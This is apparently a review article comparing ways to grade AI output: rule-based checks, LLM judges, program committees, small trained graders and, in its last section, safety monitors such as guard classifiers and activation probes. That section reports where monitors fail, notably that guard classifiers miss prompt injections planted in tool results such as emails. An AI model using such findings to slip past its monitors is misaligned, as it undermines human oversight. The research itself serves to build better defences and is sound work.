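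*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such checks with expert opinion. Six web-agent researchers labelled 1,302 runs, by four models on five benchmarks, as successes or failures. When two people labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they missed 44% of the successful runs. The most precise of the 12 LLM judges, a prompted GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1% but a precision of only 69.8%, so nearly a third of the runs it passed were failures.

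One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the name by itself. The effect on reported success rates in WebArena is large:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
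| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules understated every agent's success rate and the judge overstated it, but the size of the error varied by agent. The rules scored Claude 24 points too low and Qwen only 4, while the judge scored Claude 9 points too high and Qwen 19. As a result, both ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts' figures put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. However, the judge scored GPT-4o and Llama below the experts' figures on WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks.

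Many of the judge's mistakes came from relying on the agent's own account. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. A rule that checks the shop's records for an order cannot make this mistake, whatever the agent writes. This is the best argument for rules in agent testing. The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better, since GPT-5.5 reached 96% agreement with people in *SkillForgeBench*. But it would still rely partly on the agent's account unless it could check the state of the site.

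Precision also varied with the kind of site. It was 100% on WorkArena, which has 18 basic tasks on a single business software platform, and 25% on AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks on the open web. Both sets are small, but the direction of the difference makes sense because an exact check is much easier to write for software whose contents the tester controls.

Developers have since tried to repair the rules. WebArena-Verified, a revision of WebArena, replaces loose string matching with comparisons that take the type of answer into account. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed with checking in mind. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. An agent has to achieve 231 goals in every design, which makes 1,386 tasks. A fixed program decides whether each task succeeded. The shop issues a unique confirmation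 code once an order goes through, which gives a program an exact value to check for.

Ishmam and Marino report that these programs agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of runs. The runs came from a "teacher" agent that followed human-refined plans and rarely failed. The judge passed 757 of its 768 attempts at the training tasks, so a program that accepted every attempt would have agreed with the judge on 98.6% of them. The result is good evidence that the programs seldom make the main mistake of the older rules, which was rejecting successes. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch an agent that had not done the task, because those attempts included only 11 failures.

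In software, the usual rule is a unit test. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and then runs tests on the model's fix. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems, but faults remained. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Like string matching, a unit test can reject a correct solution that differs from the expected one, for example because the test requires a particular function name or error message that isn't in the bug report.

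### How programs can score open-ended answers

When there is no reference answer or end state to inspect, a program has to measure quality directly. *Codifying the Judge* describes PAJAMA, a system that does this with a committee of small programs. Given a question and two responses, PAJAMA decides which response is better.

1. Rubric. The developers wrote ten short rubrics, each on a quality that code can measure at least roughly. Examples are relevance to the question, readability, completeness, logical coherence and the amount of concrete evidence.
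2. Program. A language model receives one rubric and ten labelled examples from the dataset, and writes a Python function that takes a question and a response and returns a score. The function may use ordinary text and arithmetic tools but no machine-learning libraries. A program for coherence, for example, might measure how far the vocabulary drifts from one part of the response to the next, and deduct points if the text breaks off. A filter discards programs that closely resemble earlier ones.
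3. Normalized score. The programs use different scales, so PAJAMA rescales each program's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then subtracts the second response's score from the first's.
4. Threshold. If the difference is no larger than the program's threshold, the program abstains. Otherwise it votes for the response with the higher score. The developers try thresholds from 0 to 0.14 on a set of labelled pairs and keep the most accurate one for each program.
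5. Weighted vote. PAJAMA drops programs that do worse than chance on the labelled pairs and keeps the best of the rest. A statistical model estimates how reliable each remaining program is from the pattern of agreement among them, and gives the more reliable ones more weight. The result is a probability that the first response is better.

Suppose a program's scores range from 20 to 90, and it gives response A 62 and response B 48. The rescaled scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is above a threshold of 0.05, so the program votes for A.

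Suppose this program votes for A and is right 75% of the time, while two others, right 65% and 60% of the time, vote for B. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the correct weight for each vote is the logarithm of the program's odds of being right. That gives 1.10 for A and 0.62 + 0.41 = 1.03 for B, so the weighted vote chooses A, with a probability of about 52% of being right, although a simple majority would have chosen B. The full system sends such uncertain pairs to an LLM judge.

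In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, an earlier version of PAJAMA weighted 52 programs and reached 82.2% accuracy on one dataset, about 5 points more than a simple majority vote of the same programs.

### How accurate the programs are

The 2026 study tested the programs alone on five datasets of response pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each dataset, and PAJAMA kept between 8 and 21 of them. The whole committee abstained on about 3% of pairs, and the researchers assigned those pairs random verdicts. The table compares the programs' accuracy with that of three prompted models.

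| Dataset | Source of the true labels | Programs | OLMo-2 13B | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 85.7% | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 95.1% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| Preference-700K | People and models | 67.8% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2% | 58.8% | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 79.9% |
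| All pairs | | 78.1% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 87.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. On average, the programs scored 7.6 points below GPT-5 Thinking and 9.6 below GPT-4.1. They scored close to OLMo-2 13B and were about 47 times as fast, judging 439 pairs per second on an ordinary desktop processor, compared with 9.3 for OLMo on a graphics card.

But OLMo-2 13B is a weak judge for its size, so this comparison favors the programs. Gemma-3 4B, a smaller model, judged 84.1% of pairs correctly at about 30 pairs per second. The programs are fifteen times faster than Gemma but 6 points less accurate. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for filtering millions of training examples, but it isn't for a benchmark of a few thousand answers, which Gemma could grade in minutes.

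The averages count every pair equally, so the two datasets with purely human labels make up only about 15% of the total. The two with GPT-4 labels make up more than half, and the programs trail GPT-4.1 by the most on those two. Part of that gap may arise because large models share GPT-4's preferences, in which case it should be smaller on human labels. The evidence is mixed, since the programs beat GPT-5 Thinking by 4 points on MultiPref but lost to it by 12 on PandaLM. The researchers also removed ties and pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, so every evaluator in the table would probably do worse on unfiltered pairs.

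In further tests in *Codifying the Judge*, one program picked at random was right 62% of the time. A random committee of 20 reached 71%, and 50 programs did hardly any better. Most of the remaining gain must therefore come from filtering the programs and choosing the best with labelled pairs. The paper also reports that accuracy barely changes when the labelled set shrinks to a twentieth of its size, or about 25 pairs for most datasets. But this test kept the committee fixed and reduced only the data for the final weighting, so it does not show that 25 labels are enough to build a committee.

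Without the rubrics, the language model wrote many near-copies of the same program, and accuracy fell from 81.1% to 66.6% on JudgeLM, though it rose by a point on PandaLM. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Programs by GPT-4o were less accurate than those by Claude Opus 4.6, by 6.6 points on Prometheus and 8.3 on JudgeLM. Programs by GPT-5.5 were nearly as accurate as Opus's on JudgeLM but 6.3 points less accurate on Prometheus. Better coding models may therefore make program judges more accurate without any change in the method.

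Most of the ten rubrics describe outward signs of quality, a limit that better coding alone is unlikely to remove. The rubric for factual accuracy, for instance, has the program look for names, dates, numbers, citations and suitable hedging. Such a program can detect that a response gives a date but cannot check whether the date is right. *Codifying the Judge* acknowledges that the method suits responses that can be evaluated fairly directly and may fail on complex reasoning.

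### Programs as a cheap source of training labels

Developers also use judges to label data for a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers is better and then supplies the reward when another model is trained. Programs suit this labelling because it requires many verdicts and can tolerate some errors.

The PAJAMA study trained four reward models from Qwen2.5-3B, using 20,000 response pairs from Prometheus and 20,000 from JudgeLM. For each set, it trained one model on the GPT-4 labels that came with the data and another on labels from the programs. It tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a standard test in which a model has to pick the better of two answers.

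| Training pairs and labels | Labelling cost | Same dataset | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 68.4% | 38.8% | 55.7% | 46.0% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 79.3% | 30.0% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 38.8% | 65.1% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 67.9% | 44.5% | 72.9% | 61.0% | 61.6% |

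The reward model trained on the programs' labels averaged slightly higher on RewardBench than the one trained on GPT-4's labels, by 3.6 points with Prometheus and 4.1 with JudgeLM, and its labels cost about a fiftieth as much. It scored 5 and 7 points lower on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but the labels treated as correct there came from GPT-4, which favours the model trained on GPT-4's labels.

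The programs' clear loss is on Chat Hard with the Prometheus data, where the reward model trained on their labels was 30.0% accurate and the one trained on GPT-4's labels was 38.8% accurate. In many of this category's pairs, the worse answer looks good but does not do what the user asked. On one group of these pairs, the model trained on program labels chose correctly only 14.9% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the other model. Random guessing would get 50%, so the first model had learned to prefer the misleading answer. One would expect this when the labels come from programs that measure outward signs of quality. With the JudgeLM data, however, the programs' labels did better than GPT-4's on the same category.

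All four reward models are poor, with averages of 52% to 62%, not far above chance, which makes the overall advantage less impressive. The 2025 version of the experiment had a much stronger baseline. It used a smaller base model, Gemma-2B, and about 60,000 Prometheus pairs. The model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 91.9% on Chat and 82.3% on Reasoning, while the one trained on the programs' labels scored 75.0% and 59.5%. Across all three datasets in that experiment, program labels gave worse results than GPT-4's on Chat and Reasoning, and they gave better results on Chat Hard for two of the three. This is nearly the reverse of the later pattern with Prometheus. The two studies used different programs, base models and numbers of pairs, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together, they support the claim that program labels are cheap and usable, but not the stronger claim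 that they train better reward models than a large model's labels do.

The saving also depends on the price of the alternative. GPT-4's labels cost between $0.015 and $0.018 per pair. Grayzel paid $0.0016 to grade a whole mathematical proof with GPT-OSS-120B, and at that rate 20,000 verdicts would cost $32. If preference pairs cost about as much to judge as proofs, programs would be four or five times cheaper than a current open model, compared with fifty times cheaper than GPT-4. The gap would widen on larger datasets, since the programs cost the same to write however many pairs they label.

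## The case for small trained models that grade answers

A small language model can learn from examples which differences in wording matter, whereas someone writing rules has to foresee them all. It does best when it has a reference answer, because it then mainly has to compare the two answers rather than work out the correct one itself.

### Why a reference answer makes grading easier

A competition problem may take a page of working to solve, but a grader who knows that the answer is 204 only has to find the final number in the response and check whether it matches.

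To test how much of grading is just comparing the candidate answer with the reference, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one version of their encoder without the question. Its accuracy stayed at 93.9% on mathematics and fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple-choice tasks. On questions about a passage, it fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, probably because whether two phrases are equivalent often depends on the question. For example, "1815" matches "June 1815" if the question asks for the year, but not if it asks for the month.

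### How BERT-as-a-Judge works

The full version of this encoder is called BERT-as-a-Judge. An encoder suits the task because it can relate every word of the candidate answer to every word of the reference, whereas a model that generates text can relate each word only to earlier ones.

1. Answers. The researchers had 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, answer questions from seven benchmarks that come with training data. Three are multiple-choice (MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), two ask about a passage (SQuAD-v2 and HotpotQA) and two are mathematical (GSM8K and MATH).
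2. Labels. A larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, received each question with the candidate answer and the reference, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. This produced about a million labelled triplets, balanced across types of task and across models.
3. Training. The starting point was EuroBERT, a general-purpose encoder with 210 million parameters. For each triplet, the encoder outputs a probability *p* that the answer is correct. The penalty is −log *p* if the label is "correct" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "incorrect", so confident mistakes cost the most. A correct answer that gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the penalty, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this penalty. One pass through the data took about 20 GPU hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor).
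4. Use. The encoder accepts an answer if *p* is above 0.5. Accuracy hardly changes across a wide range of other thresholds, so users don't have to tune this number for each task.

The table compares the encoder with other evaluators on 15 benchmarks, including eight that were not in its training data. Each figure is a simple average over the tasks in that family, measured against Nemotron's labels.

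| Evaluator | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 85.8% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, prompted | 55.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B, prompted | 97.4% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-3 14B, prompted | 98.0% | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge (0.21B) | 97.7% | 89.1% | 94.0% |

The encoder beats regular expressions by 7 to 16 points and comes within a point of two prompted models about 60 times its size on multiple choice and mathematics. It has the highest average on questions about a passage, mainly because of SQuAD-v2, where it scored 89.3% and both large models scored 81.1%. Some of that lead may come from learning the labelling patterns of the model that supplied its labels.

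On two passage benchmarks outside its training data, the encoder scored lower than Gemma. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the encoder scored 88.2%, Gemma 90.0% and Qwen-3 14B 80.9%. On DROP, where questions often require counting or arithmetic, the encoder again scored 88.2%, Gemma 92.5% and Qwen 89.5%. Qwen was more accurate than the encoder on nine of the 15 tasks, but by more than one percentage point only on DROP, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ASDiv (school word problems).

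Training matters more than size in this comparison. When prompted, the smallest Qwen model was barely better than guessing on multiple choice, and fine-tuning added 37 points. The encoder still beat the fine-tuned model with a third of the parameters. However, both models had the same training compute, so the larger one could process only about a third as many examples.

Some of the other figures make an evaluator look better or worse than it is. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the encoder scored 89.8% and regular expressions scored 87.7%, but the 36 models got only about 20% of these problems right, so an evaluator that rejected every answer would have scored about 80%. BLEURT, an older trained metric, scored 26.4% on GSM8K, almost exactly the share of wrong answers. It had apparently rejected every answer at the default threshold of 0.5, so its low score may be due more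 to the threshold than to the metric.

A trained grader also removes the need for a fixed answer format, and format instructions can lower the scores of the models being tested. On CoQA, the 36 models averaged 76.5% when told to finish with an exact phrase from the passage and 86.7% when they could answer freely. Developers who allow free answers should train the encoder on them, because an encoder trained on free answers about a passage graded such answers with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for one trained on formatted answers.

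### Small models that grade without training

Laddha and colleagues tested whether small models could grade answers with only a prompt. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, produced 64,824 solutions to problems from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each of 16 judges then received the question, the reference and the full solution, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. In the short condition, the judge had 10 tokens (word pieces) for its verdict. In the long condition, it could first reason for up to 8,192 tokens. Three judges always reason, so they took part only in the long condition.

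The best judge, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the true labels 89.6% of the time. Much smaller models came close, with 88.2% for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) and 87.8% for Qwen3-4B. Below that size, accuracy fell faster, to 86.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, 76.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and 65.5% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, all in the long condition. These results, like Aggarwal and colleagues' results on complicated formulas, show that a small model does not always need fine-tuning to use a reference.

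The true agreement may be higher than 89.6%, because the labels came from a program that extracted each final answer and compared it with the key. The strongest judges all scored about 88% on ARC-Easy and just under 80% on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text. Laddha and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to the common sense it requires, but the judges were given the correct answer. On ARC-Easy, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' encoder matched its labels 99.7% of the time, while regular expressions did so only 88.2% of the time. Mistakes by the labelling program are therefore probably at least part of the reason the strongest judges all stopped at about 88%. Such mistakes would also explain why the best three-judge panel improved on Phi-4 alone by only 0.06 points.

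Reasoning before the verdict had very different effects on different tasks. The table shows accuracy on GSM-Plus, which contains altered school mathematics problems, and on WinoGrande, where the task is to identify what a pronoun or gap in a sentence refers to.

| Judge | GSM-Plus, short | GSM-Plus, long | WinoGrande, short | WinoGrande, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97.0% | 90.3% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
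| Qwen3-14B | 96.2% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% | 91.6% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2% | 94.5% | 64.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4% | 89.7% | 91.6% | 75.5% |

All five judges did worse on GSM-Plus when they reasoned at length, possibly because the short prompt limited them to the final answer, while a judge that works through a solution may reject an answer because of a step in it. Since the prompts also differed, the drop may not be due to length alone.

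The study claims more broadly that short verdicts suit mathematics and long reasoning suits general tasks. Each half of this claim holds for 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways, but a majority at least that large would arise by chance almost 30% of the time. The effect on general tasks depends on the judge, since reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's WinoGrande score by 23 points and lowered Llama's by 16. Anyone using a small judge should try both settings on their own data.

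Weaker small judges are also sensitive to the prompt. An instruction to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10 points in the short condition but hardly affected Qwen3-14B.

### Grading without a reference

Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out which answer is right or better, and reasoning then helps in mathematics too. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on the answer pairs in RewardBench. They presented every pair in both orders and compared direct verdicts with verdicts reached after reasoning. They also tried adding a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric for the type of task.

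| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, direct | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B, reasoning first | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B, direct | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B, reasoning first | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B, direct | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B, reasoning first | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| 4B, direct with reference | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
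| 4B, direct with rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |

The 4B model gained 19 points from reasoning in the Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, and almost as much on the misleading pairs in Chat Hard. Averaged over the four categories, reasoning added 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much compute. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added only 4.5 points and used about eight times as much compute. Giving the judge a reference answer written by Claude added 6 points and used 1.4 times as much compute, not counting the compute Claude used.

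The exception was Safety, where a rubric describing a proper refusal raised the 4B model to 95.3%, well above its score with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the 0.6B model's score from 47.8% to 44.0%. That model did worse than guessing on both Safety and Chat Hard, with or without reasoning, so it is too small for such comparisons.

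Scoring quality on a scale is harder still. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, the best small judge's scores for news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. On the MT-bench conversations, Phi-4's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models, while the reasoning version of Phi-4 reached 0.57. These correlations are moderate at best, and the MT-bench figures measure agreement only with other models, so they don't show whether people would agree with the scores.

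### Giving a small model part of the job

A developer can also train a small model to do the most repetitive part of the grading and leave the verdict to a large one. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Illusion of Progress?* for web agents, whose work produces a long series of screenshots. Their evaluator, WebJudge, has three stages.

1. A model lists the key requirements of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
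2. A model summarises each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Only the high-scoring screenshots go on to the next stage.
3. A model receives the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The second stage needs one model call per screenshot, and runs by OpenAI's agent Operator often had more than 100 screenshots. Xue and colleagues therefore trained WebJudge-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on outputs from four larger models to take over this stage. The other two stages still use a large model, but they need only two calls per run.

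The researchers tested WebJudge on runs by six agents, each attempting 300 tasks on live websites. At least two people labelled every run. The version with WebJudge-7B agreed with people on 87.0% of runs, compared with 85.7% when the large model o4-mini did all three stages and 83.6% when GPT-4o did. On runs by the three agents that had supplied no training data, it averaged 86.0%, against 84.1% for o4-mini. The small model saved most of the large-model calls without reducing accuracy. These results give good support for training a small model to select evidence, but they don't support letting one decide whether an agent succeeded.

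### Checking against a source text

Some grading tasks provide a source text but no reference answer. A fact-checking model, for example, decides whether a source document supports a claim. It has to find and interpret the relevant passage, which involves more than matching two short answers. The problem is similar for a translation metric that works without a reference translation, because it has to compare the translation with a text in another language.

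Translation is also where learned metrics have the longest record. COMET-22, for instance, is an encoder fine-tuned on human ratings of translations from 2017 to 2019. It takes the source text, the translation and a reference, and outputs a score. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, compares such metrics with other evaluators. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 evaluators and 16 language pairs. The organisers checked how well each evaluator identified the better translation system overall, and how well it ranked different translations of the same segment.

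LLM judges did best at comparing whole systems. For individual segments, three metrics with no training on human ratings (chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore) ranked highest, ahead of both the LLM judges and the learned metrics. The chrF metric counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, while YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare word meanings using an encoder's internal representations.

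Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. Trained metrics had done well in recent years. The texts were deliberately difficult, and the languages included Maasai and Bhojpuri, for which a metric trained on older ratings may have had few or no examples. The organisers also used chrF to choose which texts people would rate, keeping the half on which the systems' translations differed most. This may have helped chrF. Still, the result suggests that a human reference can help more than a larger model or training on ratings for ranking individual translations.

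Trained evaluators have done better in other comparisons. *Remedy-R* (2025) introduces one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. On the WMT22 test set, the 7-billion-parameter version beat open LLM judges with 70 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter version beat a judge based on GPT-4. Those judges are old, so the results show what training can add to a small model but not how it would compare with a current large one.

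A current large model can also be fairly economical when used sparingly. For the WMT26 task, *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score up to 20 segments per call, with reasoning off and no explanations. Scoring the whole test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. During development, Garland and Berger discarded prompts that did no better than two learned metrics, CometKiwi22 and xCOMET-XL, on data from earlier years. The paper was written before the official results, so the system's ranking against other entries was still unknown.

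### Labels, hardware and running costs

Labeling the data for an encoder is likely to cost more than training it. Grayzel paid $0.0016 per proof to have GPT-OSS-120B grade proofs, and at that price a million labels would cost $1,600. The 20 GPU hours of training would cost $100 even at $5 an hour. Short answers should be cheaper to grade than proofs, but the developer must also generate the candidate answers.

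Most of those labels may be unnecessary. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that 100,000 labels were enough for multiple choice and mathematics, which cuts training to about 2 GPU hours. Grading of answers to questions about a passage kept improving with more data.

After training, the encoder needs very little hardware. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 0.4 gigabytes of memory. A 14-billion-parameter judge takes up 28 gigabytes and needs a large graphics card. At 0.2 seconds per answer, the encoder could grade 100,000 answers on a single laptop processor in under six hours.

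A prompted small judge needs no labels except those used to test it, but costs more per answer. Laddha and colleagues estimate that a short verdict can cost nearly 800 times less than a long one, but they leave out the cost of the prompt and assume that a reasoning judge uses all 8,192 tokens. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the saving is at most about 32-fold. If the judge also uses only 1,000 tokens for reasoning, the saving falls to about fivefold.

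The cost of labels also determines when training is worthwhile. Buying 100,000 labels from a large model costs about as much as having it grade 100,000 answers directly. A new encoder therefore saves money only after it has graded at least as many answers as it had training labels, and a change in the grading criteria may require new labels. For a benchmark of a few thousand answers, a prompted model is cheaper unless a suitable encoder already exists. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have published theirs, so anyone grading similar English-language questions against a reference can use it without paying for labels or training.

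## The case for small classifiers and activation probes in safety monitoring

Training an evaluator quickly pays for itself in live monitoring, because a safety monitor has to process every message that users send to a deployed model, and usually every reply. The monitor also has to flag harmful content before the harm is done, so a slow one is a problem even if the operator can afford to run it.

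### The cost of reading everything

A monitor as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Long conversations make this worse. A request may look harmful only in the light of earlier messages, so a text-reading monitor often rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives. If a conversation has N messages of L tokens each, the monitor reads

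L + 2L + … + NL = L × N(N + 1)/2 tokens,

which grows with the square of N. With 30 messages of 200 tokens, the conversation is 6,000 tokens long and the monitor reads 93,000. With 60 messages, the conversation doubles to 12,000 tokens and the monitor reads 366,000.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, derive this growth and add that the real gap is usually smaller, for instance because a monitor can run on the agent's messages alone. Storing the computation for text already read also reduces the compute needed to reread it. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute for a whole system in which a low-compute probe screens all traffic and a stronger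 classifier checks only what the probe flags.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate. In a million messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

Better recall would hardly improve precision, the share of alarms that are real. Catching all 100 harmful messages would raise precision to only 9%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. A test set in which half the items are harmful would not reveal this problem, because the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9% on it.

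Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the user, the monitor rejects eleven harmless messages for every harmful one. If it only triggers a second check, the operator pays for about 1,090 of those checks instead of a million.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's system, reports that the full system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A rate of 0.05% is 500 flags per million items, so if one item in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

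### Guard classifiers that read text

A guard classifier is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Its developers label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and the classifier infers the policy from those labels. According to OpenAI, the classifier is never given the policy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, instead takes both the policy and the content as input and reasons about them before giving a verdict.

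OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. OpenAI has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, but the report gives no figures for such classifiers, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

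The report's other results show how hard it was for models of that time to apply a written policy. In one test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general model, 43.2%. On an older moderation set, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had the same F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), 82.9%, although one is six times the size of the other.

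Pramod and colleagues tested guard classifiers on longer material, a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working with tools. In one part, the user pursues a harmful goal over a series of requests. In the other, called prompt injection, a tool result such as an email contains a malicious instruction. Both parts include transcripts in which the agent does nothing harmful. They compared 17 monitor configurations, all of which read text, so the results provide no evidence about probes.

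The table shows the three guard configurations and three prompted models. The prompted models read the conversation so far and rate the agent's latest action. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall is the highest share of harmful transcripts that each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

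| Monitor | User misuse, AUC | User misuse, recall | Injection, AUC | Injection, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.913 | 83.4% | 0.803 | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 with the benchmark's policy | 0.928 | 89.5% | 0.802 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.897 | 69.3% | 0.634 | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, prompted | 0.901 | 77.9% | 0.814 | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, prompted | 0.942 | 89.5% | 0.919 | 72.9% |
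| Gemma 4 26B, prompted | 0.953 | 95.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |

The guards did fairly well on user misuse but poorly on injection, which was not a category in their training. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own policy hardly changed its injection results. Guards designed for agent transcripts have since appeared and may do better. The prompted Qwen3.5 4B matched or beat both guards with a third of Llama Guard's parameters, so the guards' small size does not explain their weak results. However, the prompted models had the advantage of averaging five verdicts per message.

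What the monitor was asked to judge mattered more than the monitor's size. When Gemma 4 judged the intent of the whole conversation instead of the agent's latest action, its AUC on injection fell from 0.985 to 0.521. The harmless transcripts also contain the malicious instruction, which the agent ignores, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction can't tell them from the harmful ones. The guards had a similar problem with refusals. In transcripts where the agent refused at the first harmful step, Llama Guard 4 flagged about 31% and Qwen3Guard 36%, because of something earlier in the conversation.

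A 10% false alarm rate is also far too high for live use, since it would produce about 100,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Many of the prompted monitors cannot achieve a much lower rate because they score transcripts from 1 to 10 and give the top score to too many harmless ones. With false alarms limited to 2%, five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and task had no usable threshold. A classifier or probe that returns a probability allows much finer adjustment of the threshold.

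### How an activation probe works

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and updates this list at every layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe takes them from one layer, usually near the middle. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, set out the standard form:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

s = b + w · z

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

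Here h_t is the list of activations for token t, and z is the average of these lists over all T tokens. The probe multiplies each number in z by a learned weight from the list w, then adds the products and a constant b to get the score s. The last line turns s into a probability p that the text is harmful.

To train the probe, developers run labelled texts through the monitored model and record the activations. They then adjust w and b to reduce the same penalty used to train BERT-as-a-Judge. The monitored model doesn't change. It already computes the activations when it answers a user, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token and doesn't need to process the conversation again.

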